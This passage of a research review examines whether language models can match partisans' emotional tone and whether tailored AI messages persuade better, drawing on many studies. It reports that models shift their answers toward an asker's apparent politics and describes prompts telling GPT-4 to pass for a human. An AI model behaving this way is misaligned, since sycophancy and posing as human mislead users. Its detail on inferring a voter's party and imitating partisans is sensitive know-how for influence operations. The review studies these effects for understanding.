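The actual calculation also blends related emotions before comparing the profiles, so a model that expresses joy where people express love loses little. He and colleagues took the relations from Plutchik's wheel, a diagram that puts similar emotions side by side and opposite ones across from each other. In the toy case, blending (and rescaling the shares to add up to one) raises the model's alignment with the conservatives from 0.61 to 0.90, and the alignment between the two sides from 0.80 to 0.94. A model can therefore score 0.90 while expressing hope where people express fury, so the score means little without a human baseline. The wheel also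 places anger directly opposite fear but fairly close to optimism. That is an odd assumption for political messages, which are often meant to provoke anger and fear together.

### What the 36 models wrote

Under default prompts, nearly all the models were further in emotional tone from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups were from each other. On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives. Zihao He and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned about the pandemic largely from social media, where liberal views dominate. On abortion, which people argued about long before Twitter, the models showed no significant tilt toward either side.

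Steering a model by naming a side in the prompt had almost no effect on base models, which have only learned to continue a text. It worked better on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. On COVID-19, 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models moved closer to the named side, but the effect was weaker on abortion. After steering, nearly all the models were still below the human baseline, and their liberal tilt on COVID-19 had barely changed. GPT-3.5, one of the more sophisticated models in the study, was the least aligned with either side.

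In the models that improved, steering towards either party tended to bring the text closer to both parties' tweets, and conservative steering did this better than liberal steering. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 expressed much less anger and disgust than real people did, and much more optimism, both by default and when writing as liberals. Conservative prompts shifted the text towards negative emotions, which were common in both groups' tweets. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from sounding less cheerful rather than more like a particular party.

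The study also doesn't quite test what a campaign would need. The steered prompts probably changed the position along with the emotion, because conservatives who tweet about mask mandates mostly oppose them and liberals mostly support them. The Mill Road campaign needs to argue one position in two emotional registers. That could be harder for a model, since its training data probably contain few tweets in which angry conservatives support mask mandates.

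A model that matches a group's average emotional profile may also fail to suit an individual reader. It could match the profile exactly by making half of its tweets furious and half cheerful, but each reader would see only one tweet. The people who tweet about abortion are also not typical of the people who vote on it.

The classifiers are another weak point. The emotion classifier had an F1 score of 0.713 on its benchmark, and the moral classifier scored 0.71 on a sample of the COVID-19 tweets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. He and colleagues argue that errors matter less here because the same classifiers scored the human and the machine text. That is right if the classifiers make the same errors on both, but the emotion classifier was trained on human tweets and may make different errors on polished machine prose.

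### From too cheerful to exaggerated

The shortage of anger has persisted in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) created 537 simulated Americans and Canadians with ages, personalities, moral values and political leanings. They compared the personas' emotional responses to events, including the overturning of Roe v. Wade, with the reactions of real Facebook users. The personas reproduced several of the differences between groups but expressed too little anger. The comparison could account for part of that gap, since clicking an angry face takes less anger than writing an angry post.

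Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested ways to make AI writing more like human writing. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. When the prompt described the user's interests and manner, a classifier could still tell the imitations from real replies at least 85% of the time. Emotional tone and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) were among the main clues.

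The description itself made little difference. Showing the model ten of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related past posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Many of the differences in emotional vocabulary also disappeared, although positive emotion still distinguished some models from people on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion did on Reddit. The one large model, with 70 billion parameters, was no more lifelike than the small ones. This suggests that a campaign would get more convincing imitations by giving a model real posts than by describing what Republicans are like.

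Examples can make a model exaggerate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real X users from the 2024 US presidential campaign. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, the results were often bland. DeepSeek, imitating Republicans, wrote Republican-leaning replies only about 45% of the time. When the prompt included the user's bio and 30 of their tweets, the share rose to 95%.

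Nudo and colleagues found that the models exaggerated both sides, the right more than the left, and call this generative exaggeration. About 87% of the real tweets had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag, while one Mistral model put them in nearly half of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as real users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 or 15 times as often. About 5% of the human replies were toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when the prompt gave only a political leaning, but the Gemini models exceeded the human rate when it included example tweets. Most models also tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet in their prompt.

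The results were worst for moderates. Among users without a clear leaning, the share of DeepSeek's replies that were neutral fell from 71% to 13% after it was given their tweets. A campaign may not mind an overheated tone when rallying committed supporters, but the people it hopes to persuade are often moderates. In the charity experiment described earlier, moderate partisans liked their own side's advertisement hardly more than the neutral one, and a caricature of their side seems unlikely to do better.

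The exaggeration may arise partly because models learn what a party sounds like from people outside it. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, cite evidence that a model given a demographic label in its prompt tends to echo how outsiders talk about that group. A "Republican" message may therefore reflect a Democrat's idea of a Republican. When Kang and colleagues replaced the labels with invented life stories in the form of long interviews, their models' survey answers came up to 87% closer to those of real partisans. They also found that base models kept a wider range of tone than chat models. However, they measured survey answers about the two parties, so the improvement may not extend to how the personas write.

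*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint that models may stereotype partisans. The study asked six small models to play a left-leaning or right-leaning user and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets without manipulative techniques, both personas averaged about 3.4. For tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the left-leaning average dropped to 2.4 while the right-leaning one stayed at 3.4. The gap was smaller for news articles. The tweets that used these techniques may also have taken different positions on the war from those that didn't, and without ratings from real partisans it is hard to say whether the models were repeating a stereotype or describing a real difference.

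Another option is to train a model on partisan text. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama-2 model on 4.7 million tweets from each side. The training took 90 hours on one graphics processor, which almost any campaign could afford. The model learned each side's emotional and moral tendencies better than that side's positions. Pagan and colleagues had mixed results with the same approach, perhaps because they were trying to imitate individual users rather than whole parties.

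Writing for millions of readers also requires variety. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write 3,000 tweets in the style of Donald Trump and 3,000 in the style of Barack Obama. The imitations did not fully reproduce the emotional density of the originals, and they were repetitive. In Trump's real tweets, the number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.090. In the imitations it was between 0.011 and 0.028, probably in part because they kept to economics and healthcare. Nudo and colleagues also found that models' vocabulary looked rich in a few tweets but repetitive in thousands, so someone who receives a single message would not notice the repetition.

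These studies mostly tested small models, or large ones from 2024, so they may well understate what the best current models can do. They also rely on software to judge the text, and people may be less sensitive to the differences. In the role-playing experiment in the next section, readers themselves said which party they thought GPT-4 was writing for.

### How messages change with the target group

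An audit of targeted text holds the position constant, changes only the description of the reader, and checks how the message changes. This is closer to what a campaign does than asking for a liberal or a conservative tweet. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 for 1,320 short messages about energy. Half of the audience descriptions specified men and half specified women, in four age groups. The prompts also specified a US region, a theme such as patriotism or the economy, and whether to support fossil fuels or clean energy.

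All three models wrote more assertively to men than to women, using more words like "will" and "must" and fewer like "might". The difference was statistically significant but small. On a scale from −1 (only hedges) to 1 (only certainty), GPT-4o's messages averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women. Messages to women more often used caring or emotional language, and messages to men more often expressed approval of a policy. In a smaller test whose prompts gave only gender, age and stance, warm words were especially common in messages to people over 65.

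The models changed the arguments as well as the tone, even with the position fixed. One Mistral message told older men that clean energy would save them cash for fishing trips, while another told older women that their grandchildren would thank them. A researcher who wants to isolate tone has to specify the facts and reasons in the prompt and then check that the model kept to them.

Islam's audit shows that a two-word description of the audience can shift a message's emotional register without any instruction about emotion, but it did not vary the reader's party or measure persuasion.

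The models' default wording may matter too. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compared the vocabulary of model text with speeches in Congress and found that the models used more phrases typical of Democrats than of Republicans. If that holds for the models a campaign uses, a message it thinks of as generic may already sound slightly Democratic, and a Republican version would need more rewording than a Democratic one.

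### Inferring a reader's politics and mood

Language models are good at recognising partisan language. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o rated the partisanship of television news segments. Its ratings correlated at 0.92 with the average of three trained research assistants, and it agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other. A campaign could use such ratings to check whether a draft sounds Republican enough.

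Guessing a person's politics is harder, because most of what people write isn't political. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether users of Debate.org and Reddit were Democrats or Republicans. Debate.org users had stated their party, while the researchers inferred Reddit users' party from their well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The table shows F1 scores, where random guessing would give 0.5.

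| What GPT-4o based its guess on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, one text means all of a user's sampled comments in one forum. The bottom two rows combine the guesses that GPT-4o was most confident about for each user. The best older classifiers, which needed task-specific training, reached only 0.612 and 0.579 on single texts. Writing about religion revealed almost as much as writing about politics, at 0.742 on Debate.org, while writing about sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. GPT-4o also picked up on names that have become political symbols, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

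A single post is usually weak evidence of someone's party, but a history of posts is fairly good evidence. When the two parties are equally common, an F1 score of 0.80 means roughly 80% of the guesses are right. In the first section's rough calculation, a sender needed 88% to break even. On the same assumptions, tailoring at 80% accuracy would do about 0.28 points worse per reader than sending everyone the generic message.

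A careful sender would tailor messages only when the model is confident and send everyone else the generic one. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Its guesses were no better than chance at the lowest rating, but its F1 score was above 0.8 at the highest. Newer models probably do better. But ordinary voters would be harder to classify than the Reddit users in this test, who were clear partisans upvoted by their own side and included no independents.

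A campaign can often look up a voter's party, but voter files don't list moods, which the messages in the tax experiment were written to match. Software can try to detect emotion in what someone has just written. The classifier that He and colleagues used in 2024 had an F1 score of 0.713, among the best for tweets at the time. They also report an average accuracy above 0.9 on abortion tweets, but that figure overstates how well the classifier detects emotion. If only one tweet in ten expresses love, a classifier that never detects love is right 90% of the time. Even a perfect classifier would only identify the emotion in the text, and someone who posted an angry tweet may be calm by the time the campaign's message arrives.

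A chatbot has a current sample of its user's writing, and it may adjust to that user without any campaign telling it to. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put 1,540 survey questions to six leading models. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57 to 63% of the questions, and on 75 to 82% of the most partisan ones. The study attributes part of this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever seems to be asking, because the models shifted their answers towards the asker's apparent politics. The study measured the positions the models took. A similar audit of their tone would show whether they also pick up the user's emotional register.

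## GPT-4 writing as a Democrat or a Republican

In late 2023, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the closest test of whether writing like a partisan makes GPT-4 more convincing to partisans. GPT-4 argued both sides of three polarised issues, sometimes as a Democrat, sometimes as a Republican and sometimes with no assigned identity, and 4,955 Americans read its messages. On average, messages written in the role of the reader's own party were no more persuasive than those written with no assigned identity.

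### How the experiment worked

The three statements were that vaccine mandates are mostly a good response to pandemics, that US elections are mostly rigged, and that deportations are mostly a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each one, with a target length of 187 words.

For the role-play versions, the researchers told the model to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to pick arguments that person would find persuasive. It had to do this even for positions the party usually opposes, so the "Democrat" argued for deportations as well as against them. Earlier research had found that explicit party labels are persuasive in themselves, so the researchers banned them, along with any mention of liberals or conservatives. They also told the model to pass for a human. For the plain version, they gave the model the same request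 without the role.

The researchers randomly assigned participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to nine groups. One group read nothing. Each of the other eight read one message on each issue. Within a group, the messages were either all for the statements or all against them, and all came from the same kind of writer: GPT-4 as a Democrat, GPT-4 as a Republican, plain GPT-4, or professional political consultants. Participants then answered four questions on each issue, on scales from 0 to 100.

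A message counts as matched if GPT-4 wrote it as a member of the reader's own party. Testing both roles on readers from both parties keeps differences in message quality from looking like an effect of matching. If the Democratic version of an argument moved everyone two points further, it would raise the matched average among Democrats and the mismatched average among Republicans by the same amount.

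### What the match added

When the messages argued for a statement, matched role-play produced 1.71 points more agreement than mismatched role-play (P = 0.112). When they argued against it, matched role-play produced 0.58 points less agreement (P = 0.600). Those messages were meant to lower agreement, so the matched ones were slightly more persuasive here too. Neither difference is statistically significant.

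The comparison with plain GPT-4 measures the gain from tailoring. The published differences are 1.23 for messages in favour (P = 0.258) and 1.28 for messages against (P = 0.244). By the same convention, the first is a small gain and the second is a small loss, so they almost cancel out.

The table reverses signs where necessary so that a positive number always means matched role-play was more persuasive. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

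| What the message argued | Against mismatched role-play | Against plain GPT-4 | Against consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.26* | +2.55 | +6.69* |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 | −1.58 |
| For deportations | +1.21 | +1.48 | +4.88* |
| Against deportations | −1.41 | −1.06 | −1.13 |
| Against vaccine mandates | +3.69* | −0.33 | +5.94* |
| For vaccine mandates | −0.34 | −0.34 | +1.15 |

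Matched messages clearly did better than mismatched ones in two cases, when arguing that elections are rigged and when arguing against vaccine mandates. On vaccine mandates, the difference came entirely from the harm done by mismatching. Matched messages did no better than plain GPT-4, while mismatched ones did about four points worse, much as mis-tailored messages did on NATO in Hackenburg and Margetts's microtargeting experiment. On rigged elections, more than half of the 4.26-point difference seems to be a real gain over plain GPT-4, although that gain (P = 0.024) is not significant after the correction.

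Both exceptions are positions associated with the American right. Matching beat mismatching on all three right-leaning positions, by an average of about 3 points, and did slightly worse on all three left-leaning ones. Averaging the "for" messages hides this pattern because two of them lean right and one leans left. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and four of the six results could easily be chance, so the pattern is tentative and needs a follow-up study.

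*Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* suggests that the gain on rigged elections came mostly from Democrats. Those who read the claim in Democratic terms moved 3.71 points further than those who read plain GPT-4's version. The average gain across both parties was 2.55 points, so the gain among Republicans must have been roughly 1.4. Moral reframing would predict a larger gain among Democrats, although they may also have had more room to move.

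However, tone probably does not explain the effect. A Democrat's case that elections are rigged could cite gerrymandering and voter suppression, while a Republican's could cite mail-in ballots. Instructing GPT-4 to choose arguments that partisans find persuasive encourages this kind of substitution. If GPT-4 did this, the two messages contained different facts, and a Democrat who agreed with the Democratic message had not been persuaded of what Republicans usually mean by a rigged election.

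### The comparison with political consultants

Even without being told to write as a Democrat or a Republican, GPT-4 beat the professional consultants by 3.01 points when arguing for the statements (P = 0.006) and by 2.35 points when arguing against them (P = 0.032). The researchers had not preregistered this analysis.

There were only eight consultants, and all were Democrats because conservative consultants were hard to recruit. They were about as persuasive as GPT-4 on the left-leaning positions but clearly less persuasive on the right-leaning ones, which they presumably did not believe. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so there is no obvious sign that they tried less hard, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they opposed. They also wrote short essays alone, whereas campaign consultants often work in teams and spend weeks on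 a message.

The study's largest effects come from this comparison. Among Democrats, matched role-play beat the consultants by 12.99 points on the claim that elections are rigged, 8.43 in favour of deportations and 7.44 against vaccine mandates. The partisan role accounts for only 3.71 of the 12.99 points, because plain GPT-4 also beat the consultants by about 9.

### Whether readers noticed the party

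After each message, participants guessed the writer's politics from six options, two of them Democratic and two Republican. They identified the party GPT-4 was writing as only 46% of the time, while random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

The experiment made it unusually hard to guess the writer's party, because half of the role-play messages argued for a position that the assumed party normally opposes. A reader who went by the position alone would have been wrong about half the time. A better way to judge the role-play is to compare it with plain GPT-4, which argued for the same six positions. Readers thought a Democrat had written the plain messages 44.8% of the time, compared with 51.1% when GPT-4 was playing a Democrat. They thought a Republican had written the plain messages 35.4% of the time, compared with 41.6% when GPT-4 was playing a Republican.

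About 6 readers in 100 therefore saw the writer differently because of the role. Even if the similarity effect moved each of them 10 points further, the average gain would be 0.6 points, too small for this experiment to detect. This limit applies only to effects that depend on recognising the writer's party, and a reader could respond to a familiar value or kind of anger without thinking about party. Readers also guessed the writer's party after answering the opinion questions, so some may have decided that the writer shared their party because the message had convinced them.

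Plain GPT-4 sounded more Democratic to readers than the consultants did, even though the consultants were Democrats. Readers took the consultants for Democrats 40.6% of the time and for Republicans 42.4% of the time. GPT-4's result fits the earlier evidence that the models' default vocabulary leans Democratic, and it means the experiment's baseline was not perfectly neutral.

Participants also guessed who had written each message, choosing from eight options that included an AI language model. They chose AI for 18.8% of the messages by GPT-4 writing as a Democrat, 25.3% of those by GPT-4 writing as a Republican, 27.1% of those by plain GPT-4 and 25.0% of those by the consultants. AI was the most common guess for both human and machine text, so these guesses are weak evidence of how well people can recognise AI writing.

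Suspicion had been growing quickly. When Bai and colleagues asked the same question in early 2023, 5% of participants suspected AI, and in the microtargeting experiment of mid-2023 about 15% did. Hackenburg and colleagues think people had started to suspect everything they read, rather than become better at spotting AI. If so, the slightly lower suspicion of the Democratic role-play is weak evidence that role-play helps disguise AI writing, though role-play brought no general advantage in persuasion.

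### Too faint or too crude

Hackenburg and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of role-play. GPT-4 may not accurately represent the beliefs and values of real partisans, or its training may have reduced each party's varied members to a single stereotype that real partisans find off-putting.

Later work gives the stereotype explanation some support. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), GPT-4o mini agents with full partisan profiles attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. Removing political statements from the profiles made the agents less extreme, but they then favored their own side less than real people do, and no version matched all three human benchmarks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers built chatbots that speak as supporters of one party and revised the prompt partly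 to make them sound more conversational and less like pundits.

The readers in the 2023 experiment mostly could not tell which party GPT-4 was playing, though a caricature should be easy to recognise. The ban on party labels would have removed the most obvious signs of caricature. At least in these messages, the role-play seems more likely to have been too faint to matter than too crude. Hackenburg and colleagues have published all the messages, so somebody could check this fairly easily, for instance by scoring their affective alignment with real partisans' writing on the same issues.

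### What the null result allows

The tailoring gain has a rough 95% interval of −1.5 to +1.5 points, calculated from the published P values and averaged across the messages for and against. This rules out a large benefit, such as the gain of nearly 9 points over a generic message that the pooled research on matched messages implied, taken at face value. But the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the large British study of chatbots is well within the interval.

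The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, in late 2023, telling GPT-4 to use the language and beliefs of the reader's party was not, on average, much better than asking it for a persuasive argument. A campaign could not have expected this one-line change to the prompt to add several points.

The experiment does not show that emotional matching fails. It varied language, beliefs and choice of argument together, and the researchers did not report whether the messages differed in anger, fear or hope. A badly chosen argument could have offset a gain from tone. The tone may also have hardly changed, in which case the experiment did not test emotional matching.

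A real influence operation would probably differ from the experiment in several ways. During the 2016 election, accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as liberal Americans to discourage other liberals from supporting Hillary Clinton. Such an operation can state a party identity openly, which the experiment did not allow. It can also test many versions of a message and keep the best, while Hackenburg and colleagues used three versions of each. And it can choose issues on which people have weaker opinions than they do on deportation or vaccine mandates. Each of these differences could increase the effect of role-play, though more testing and a different choice of issues would probably help generic messages too.

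### When the reader knows the chatbot's party

In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans took part in an experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). Each participant chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then exchanged up to four messages with GPT-4.1, which openly spoke as a member of either their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The experiment varied the chatbot's party and position independently, so it could separate the effects of the two.

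If a shared party makes an argument more persuasive, people should have moved further toward a disagreeing chatbot from their own party than toward one from the opposing party. Neither chatbot measurably changed people's positions compared with one from their own party that agreed with them. At least four weeks later, the differences from that baseline were 0.08 and 0.50 points, well within what chance could produce. This was a demanding test because people had chosen issues they cared about.

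The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. Kim and colleagues measured this as the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them, talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them narrowed the gap by 5.29 points, mainly because people warmed to the other party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed with them narrowed it by 3.12 points, mainly because people cooled towards their own party. Most of these effects had faded by the follow-up survey.

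People were also least satisfied talking to a chatbot that claimed to share their party but disagreed with them, though a disagreeing chatbot from the other party did only slightly better. The chatbot from their own party lowered their trust in AI about twice as much. This matters for a campaign that wants to use a partisan voice to change minds, because it must disagree with the reader to do so. A chatbot that says it is a fellow Democrat and then argues for deportations may seem like an impostor. The role-play messages may have avoided some of this because they never named a party.

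People can also form a view of a chatbot's politics from what others say about it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT in three rounds. Only the introduction differed between groups. ChatGPT had the same instructions in all of them, including to choose whatever arguments, tone and style would be most persuasive while remaining truthful.

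Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among people who first read that the model's training data leaned towards the other party. It fell by 0.86 among those who also read about donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that suggested sympathy for the other party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders. The difference between 1.20 and 0.86 is the 28% reduction mentioned earlier. The share of people who abandoned the belief completely dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, which named no party, made no measurable difference, so the effect depended on the direction of the supposed bias.

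The transcripts give some idea of why. People who had received the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest or dismissing the arguments. People listened to the source when it seemed neutral but debated it when it seemed to be an opponent.

DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test the effect of believing that a model favours one's own party. Their experiment shows that a perceived mismatch makes a model much less persuasive, but not whether a perceived match helps. The vaccine mandate messages were also less persuasive in the opposing party's voice, and using the reader's own party's voice did not help. If this holds more widely, a sender who is unsure of the reader's party does best to sound neutral, and even one who is sure may gain little by sounding partisan.

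Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found another sign of a penalty. Their 1,523 participants had three-minute conversations with various models about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants were about 6 percentage points less likely to end up on the model's side when it argued against their own party. The researchers had predicted no such difference, and it was significant only when they combined all the conversations. Party itself may not have been responsible, because people resist positions they disagree with, whoever argues for them.

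The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about models that lean politically but aren't told to persuade. Telling a model to argue one side moved people about 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than letting it discuss the issue naturally. Without that instruction, even models that Aldahoul and colleagues had chosen for their liberal or conservative positions had no detectable effect. A slightly Democratic default style is therefore unlikely to change anyone's views by itself.

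In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) varied a model's opinion and its manner separately. They had GPT-5 discuss topics such as space exploration with 1,000 people, as either an extrovert or an introvert and on either side of the question. People rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality did little or nothing, and introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and less competent. These are ratings, and people can be expected to find someone who agrees with them persuasive. Still, an extrovert's way of talking is closer to a tone than to an argument, and people did not seem to care whether the model's way of talking resembled their own.

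### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared messages that have the same facts, values and position but are written in the emotional tones of different parties. Kim and colleagues varied identity and position, DiGiuseppe and Robison varied what people believed about the model, and the role-play experiment varied several features of the text together.

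Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could have a model write up the facts of the Mill Road messages in three tones: typically Democratic, typically Republican and plain. They would check that readers could notice the difference, then randomly assign the three versions to readers from both parties.

At the precision of the 2023 experiment, a study would need about 41,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a point over the plain version. If the study asked for opinions both before and after the message, and the first answers predicted 70% of the variation in the second, about 12,000 people would be enough, which is well within the range of recent persuasion studies.

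## Tailored against generic AI messages

The role-play experiment tailored GPT-4's messages only to the reader's party. In other experiments, researchers gave models people's ages, personalities, religious beliefs or stated reasons for an opinion. Some of these experiments found that personalised messages did clearly better than generic ones, while others found little or no difference. In the largest study, the gain from personalisation was 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and most of the other results are more consistent with that estimate than they first appear.

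### Experiments that found an advantage

Several of the positive results come from matching messages to personality. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles outperformed unpersonalised ones. But *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* reports that these results concern how persuasive the messages seemed to people. Simchon and colleagues measured the same thing when they found an advantage for personality-matched political advertisements.

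Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people choose between advertisements by a language model and advertisements by human experts. Both kinds were tailored to a personality trait, either openness or neuroticism. People chose the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie, so the model could tailor an advertisement about as well as an expert. Because the comparison included no generic AI advertisements, it cannot show whether the tailoring helped.

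Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4 or another person, and gave some debaters demographic information about their opponent. According to Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had this information.

That figure compares personalised GPT-4 with people, so it combines the advantage of being GPT-4 with the advantage of having the data. The tailoring gain is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each comparison of GPT-4 with people, one with personal data and one without. With groups that small, the two versions of GPT-4 would have to differ by the equivalent of several points on a 100-point scale for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.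 The AI had personal data in only one of the meta-analysis's twelve comparisons, the one from these debates, so there is little similar evidence to compare it with.

### Experiments that found little

Hackenburg and Margetts's microtargeting experiment, described in the first section, found no benefit from tailoring. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting position, in one of four ways:

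- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's demographic and political characteristics;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn conversation modelled on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, persuasion did not increase in that order. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all had effects of about the same size, while the motivational interview was often the weakest and did not significantly change opinions on immigration. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. People also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for, again with no clear benefit from tailoring. The differences between the four methods were also generally insignificant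 within groups of people who had started with similar views.

In the study by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4's tailoring apparently changed the presentation of the messages much more than the argument. The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the results. The generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters. The researchers then had GPT-4o summarise each text's main argument in one sentence. When they plotted the summaries, the clusters largely overlapped.

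This makes the experiment more relevant to emotional tailoring than most. If a change of style had an effect of several points, it should have shown up here. But a one-sentence summary leaves out examples and supporting facts, which may have differed. GPT-4 was also free to adapt the message in any way, so the emotional register may have changed very little.

The two experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more between the methods. Argyle and colleagues conclude that any benefit from tailoring must be much smaller than theories of persuasion generally assume. Neither their results nor Hackenburg and Margetts's rule out a gain of half a point.

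### The largest test

The British study of persuasive chatbots by Hackenburg and colleagues, cited in earlier sections, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It consists of three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part 76,977 times, some more than once. The study used 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and covered 707 political issues.

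Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, explained their opinion in writing, talked to a model that tried to change it, and rated their agreement again. They only had to stay for two turns to be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting score and written explanation to the model's instructions. Another was to train models on earlier conversations that had been especially persuasive. About half of the training examples included the participant's score, explanation and nine other personal details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

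The third method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. In a random half of the conversations, the reward model's input also included the participant's personal data.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across all methods and experiments, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved opinion by 8.5 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about 5%. The study's supplement gives eleven estimates for different combinations of experiment, model type and training. They range from −0.20 to +0.94, and only four are significantly above zero.

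The two highest estimates, 0.89 and 0.94, came from open-weight Llama models that used a reward model to choose their replies. These are about double the average gain, but both intervals run from just above zero to about 1.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance rather than better engineering. Even the simplest method was inconsistent, gaining 0.62 points with GPT-4o in conversations about a wide range of issues but nothing measurable in another set about ten issues.

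Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |
| A conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 |
| A reward model to choose replies (Llama models) | +2.32 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | +1.59 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

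Hackenburg and colleagues think the small gain supports theories in which people respond to political arguments in much the same way, which would leave little for tailoring to exploit. Alternatively, people may differ a good deal and the models may have been bad at exploiting the differences. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, though it tested more ways of personalising than any earlier experiment.

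### Facts and their cost

The *Science* study also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows each instruction's effect compared with the basic one, and the number of checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Instruction | Claims per conversation (third experiment) | Effect in the third experiment | Effect across all experiments |
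|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.81 | +2.29 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | 12.4 | +1.87 | +1.37 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.16 | +1.26 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| Basic instruction | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.82 | −0.78 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.47 | −1.53 |

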